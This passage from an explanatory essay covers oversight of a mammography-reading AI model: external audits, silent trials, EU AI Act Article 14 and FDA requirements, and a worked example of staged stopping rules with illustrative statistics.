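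Someone other than the user should do this work, because users are badly placed to notice a change, as the heart-sound experiment showed. An auditor with access to every radiologist's cases can also find patterns that no single radiologist sees.

When the auditor finds a problem, the hospital can restrict the model's use without abandoning it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI system's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. For a model that only advises, the easiest downgrade is to hide its output and return to a silent trial. The hospital can then keep collecting evidence about the fault without exposing patients to it. This works only if the staff can still do the job without the model.

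### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system and, as Pozzi and colleagues note, "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, which would normally include a model that reads scans.

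An opaque model can probably meet most of the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A radiologist can ignore its output or switch it off without understanding how it works, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to follow the reasons for each answer. The requirement to understand the model's limitations is harder to meet if nobody has studied how it fails. A developer could list the groups it has tested the model on and those it hasn't. That may be enough, because the Act requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", but a list of untested groups wouldn't help a radiologist recognise a strange error.

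People who can override a model may not know when they should. A hospital could comply with the wording of the override requirement even if its radiologists never overrode the model.

In the US, a model can avoid FDA regulation as a device only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, which is closer to a requirement for reasons. That condition would be hard for an opaque model to meet, because its developer can describe the training data and test results but can't show the doctor how this patient's details led to this recommendation. A model that reads scans counts as a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its output.

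A model that fails the condition can still reach the market, but its developer has to go through the FDA's process for devices, which may reveal little about whether patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published papers for every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that buys an authorised model may therefore have to find out for itself whether the model helps.

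The law also doesn't settle people's worries about who will be liable. Shared CAIRE, a British project that studied AI tools with clinicians and actors playing patients, found that both groups expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. If clinicians do end up liable, they should have a say in the thresholds for stopping.

### One scan-reading model, stage by stage

Consider again the screening programme with 100 cancers a year, of which radiologists find 75 unaided. It screens 20,000 women a year, and one radiologist reads each scan. The hospital wants to add a model that asks for a second look at some of the scans the radiologist has cleared. With invented numbers, it might set these rules before it begins:

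| Stage | Continue only if |
|---|---|
| Test on 300 past cancers | The model flags at least 20% of the cancers that radiologists missed, even at the low end of the uncertainty range |
| Silent trial on 5,000 scans | It flags 200 to 300 scans, including at least 14 of every 19 cancers that radiologists find |
| Live use, checked monthly | It flags 55 to 110 scans, and its answers on 200 stored scans haven't changed |
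| Live use, checked yearly | It leads to at least two extra cancers found and no more than 100 healthy women recalled |

In the first stage, radiologists had originally found 225 of the 300 cancers and missed 75. The model flags 203 (90%) of the cancers they found, but this adds nothing if the radiologists would find them anyway. More importantly, it flags 30 (40%) of the 75 they missed, with an uncertainty range of about 29% to 51%, so it passes. The hospital also pools archives with its neighbours to test the model on women with implants, where it flags only 2 of 20 missed cancers. The low end of the uncertainty range for that result is about 1%, so the hospital leaves these women out and radiologists read their scans as before.

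The silent trial takes three months and delays one or two diagnoses. The model flagged 5% of ordinary scans in the archive, so the hospital expects about 250 flags during the trial. A working model would produce fewer than 200 or more than 300 by chance only about once in 800 trials, while a fault like the one in Toronto would be obvious on the first day.

The second test in the silent trial is much weaker. If radiologists find 19 cancers, a model with the expected 90% success rate should flag about 17. It would flag fewer than 14 less than 1% of the time, so the rule is to stop the trial if that happens. If the new scanners had cut the success rate to 60%, the rule would stop the trial about 84% of the time, but if the rate had fallen only to 80%, it would do so about 16% of the time. Three months is therefore long enough to detect a large drop in the success rate most of the time, but too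 short to reliably detect a small one.

In live use, the radiologist records a reading before the model responds. If the radiologist clears a scan and the model flags it, a second radiologist reads it and decides. If the model finds nothing, no message appears. About 900 scans a year go to the second radiologist. The model should flag about 10 of the 25 cancers that the first radiologist missed, and if the second radiologist recognises half of those, the programme finds five more cancers a year. The hospital expects to recall about 45 healthy women to find these five cancers.

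An auditor outside the radiology department counts the flags each month. The expected number is about 83, and a count below 55 or above 110 should occur by chance less than once in 20 years. The auditor also runs the same 200 stored scans through the model. Its answers should be identical every time, so any difference means someone has changed the software or the way it receives images. If either check fails, the hospital hides the model's output the same day and returns to the silent trial while it investigates.

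The yearly rule on cancers is a compromise. A model that finds five extra cancers a year on average would find fewer than two in about 4% of years, and the hospital would then stop using a useful model. A model that finds only one extra cancer every two years would fail the rule about 91% of the time. The limit of 100 recalls is a value judgement. If the model leads to the expected five extra cancers, the limit allows 20 unnecessary recalls for each, far fewer than the 156 that researchers estimated for CAD.

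The auditor should also check whether the radiologists are getting worse at finding cancers on their own. A regular test on stored scans with known answers would detect a decline much sooner than the yearly count of cancers they find at first reading. They are expected to find about 75 a year, but even if a decline in skill lowered that average to 60, the count would fall below 55 in only about a quarter of years.

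After two years, the hospital will know about most of the cancers that both the radiologists and the model missed. It can sort them by type of patient and scanner, look for a failure region and remove any group it finds from the model's range. Women with implants can be added to the range once a version of the model passes the 20% rule for them. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the new version starts again with the 300 past cancers, and the radiologists don't see its answers until it has completed its own silent trial.
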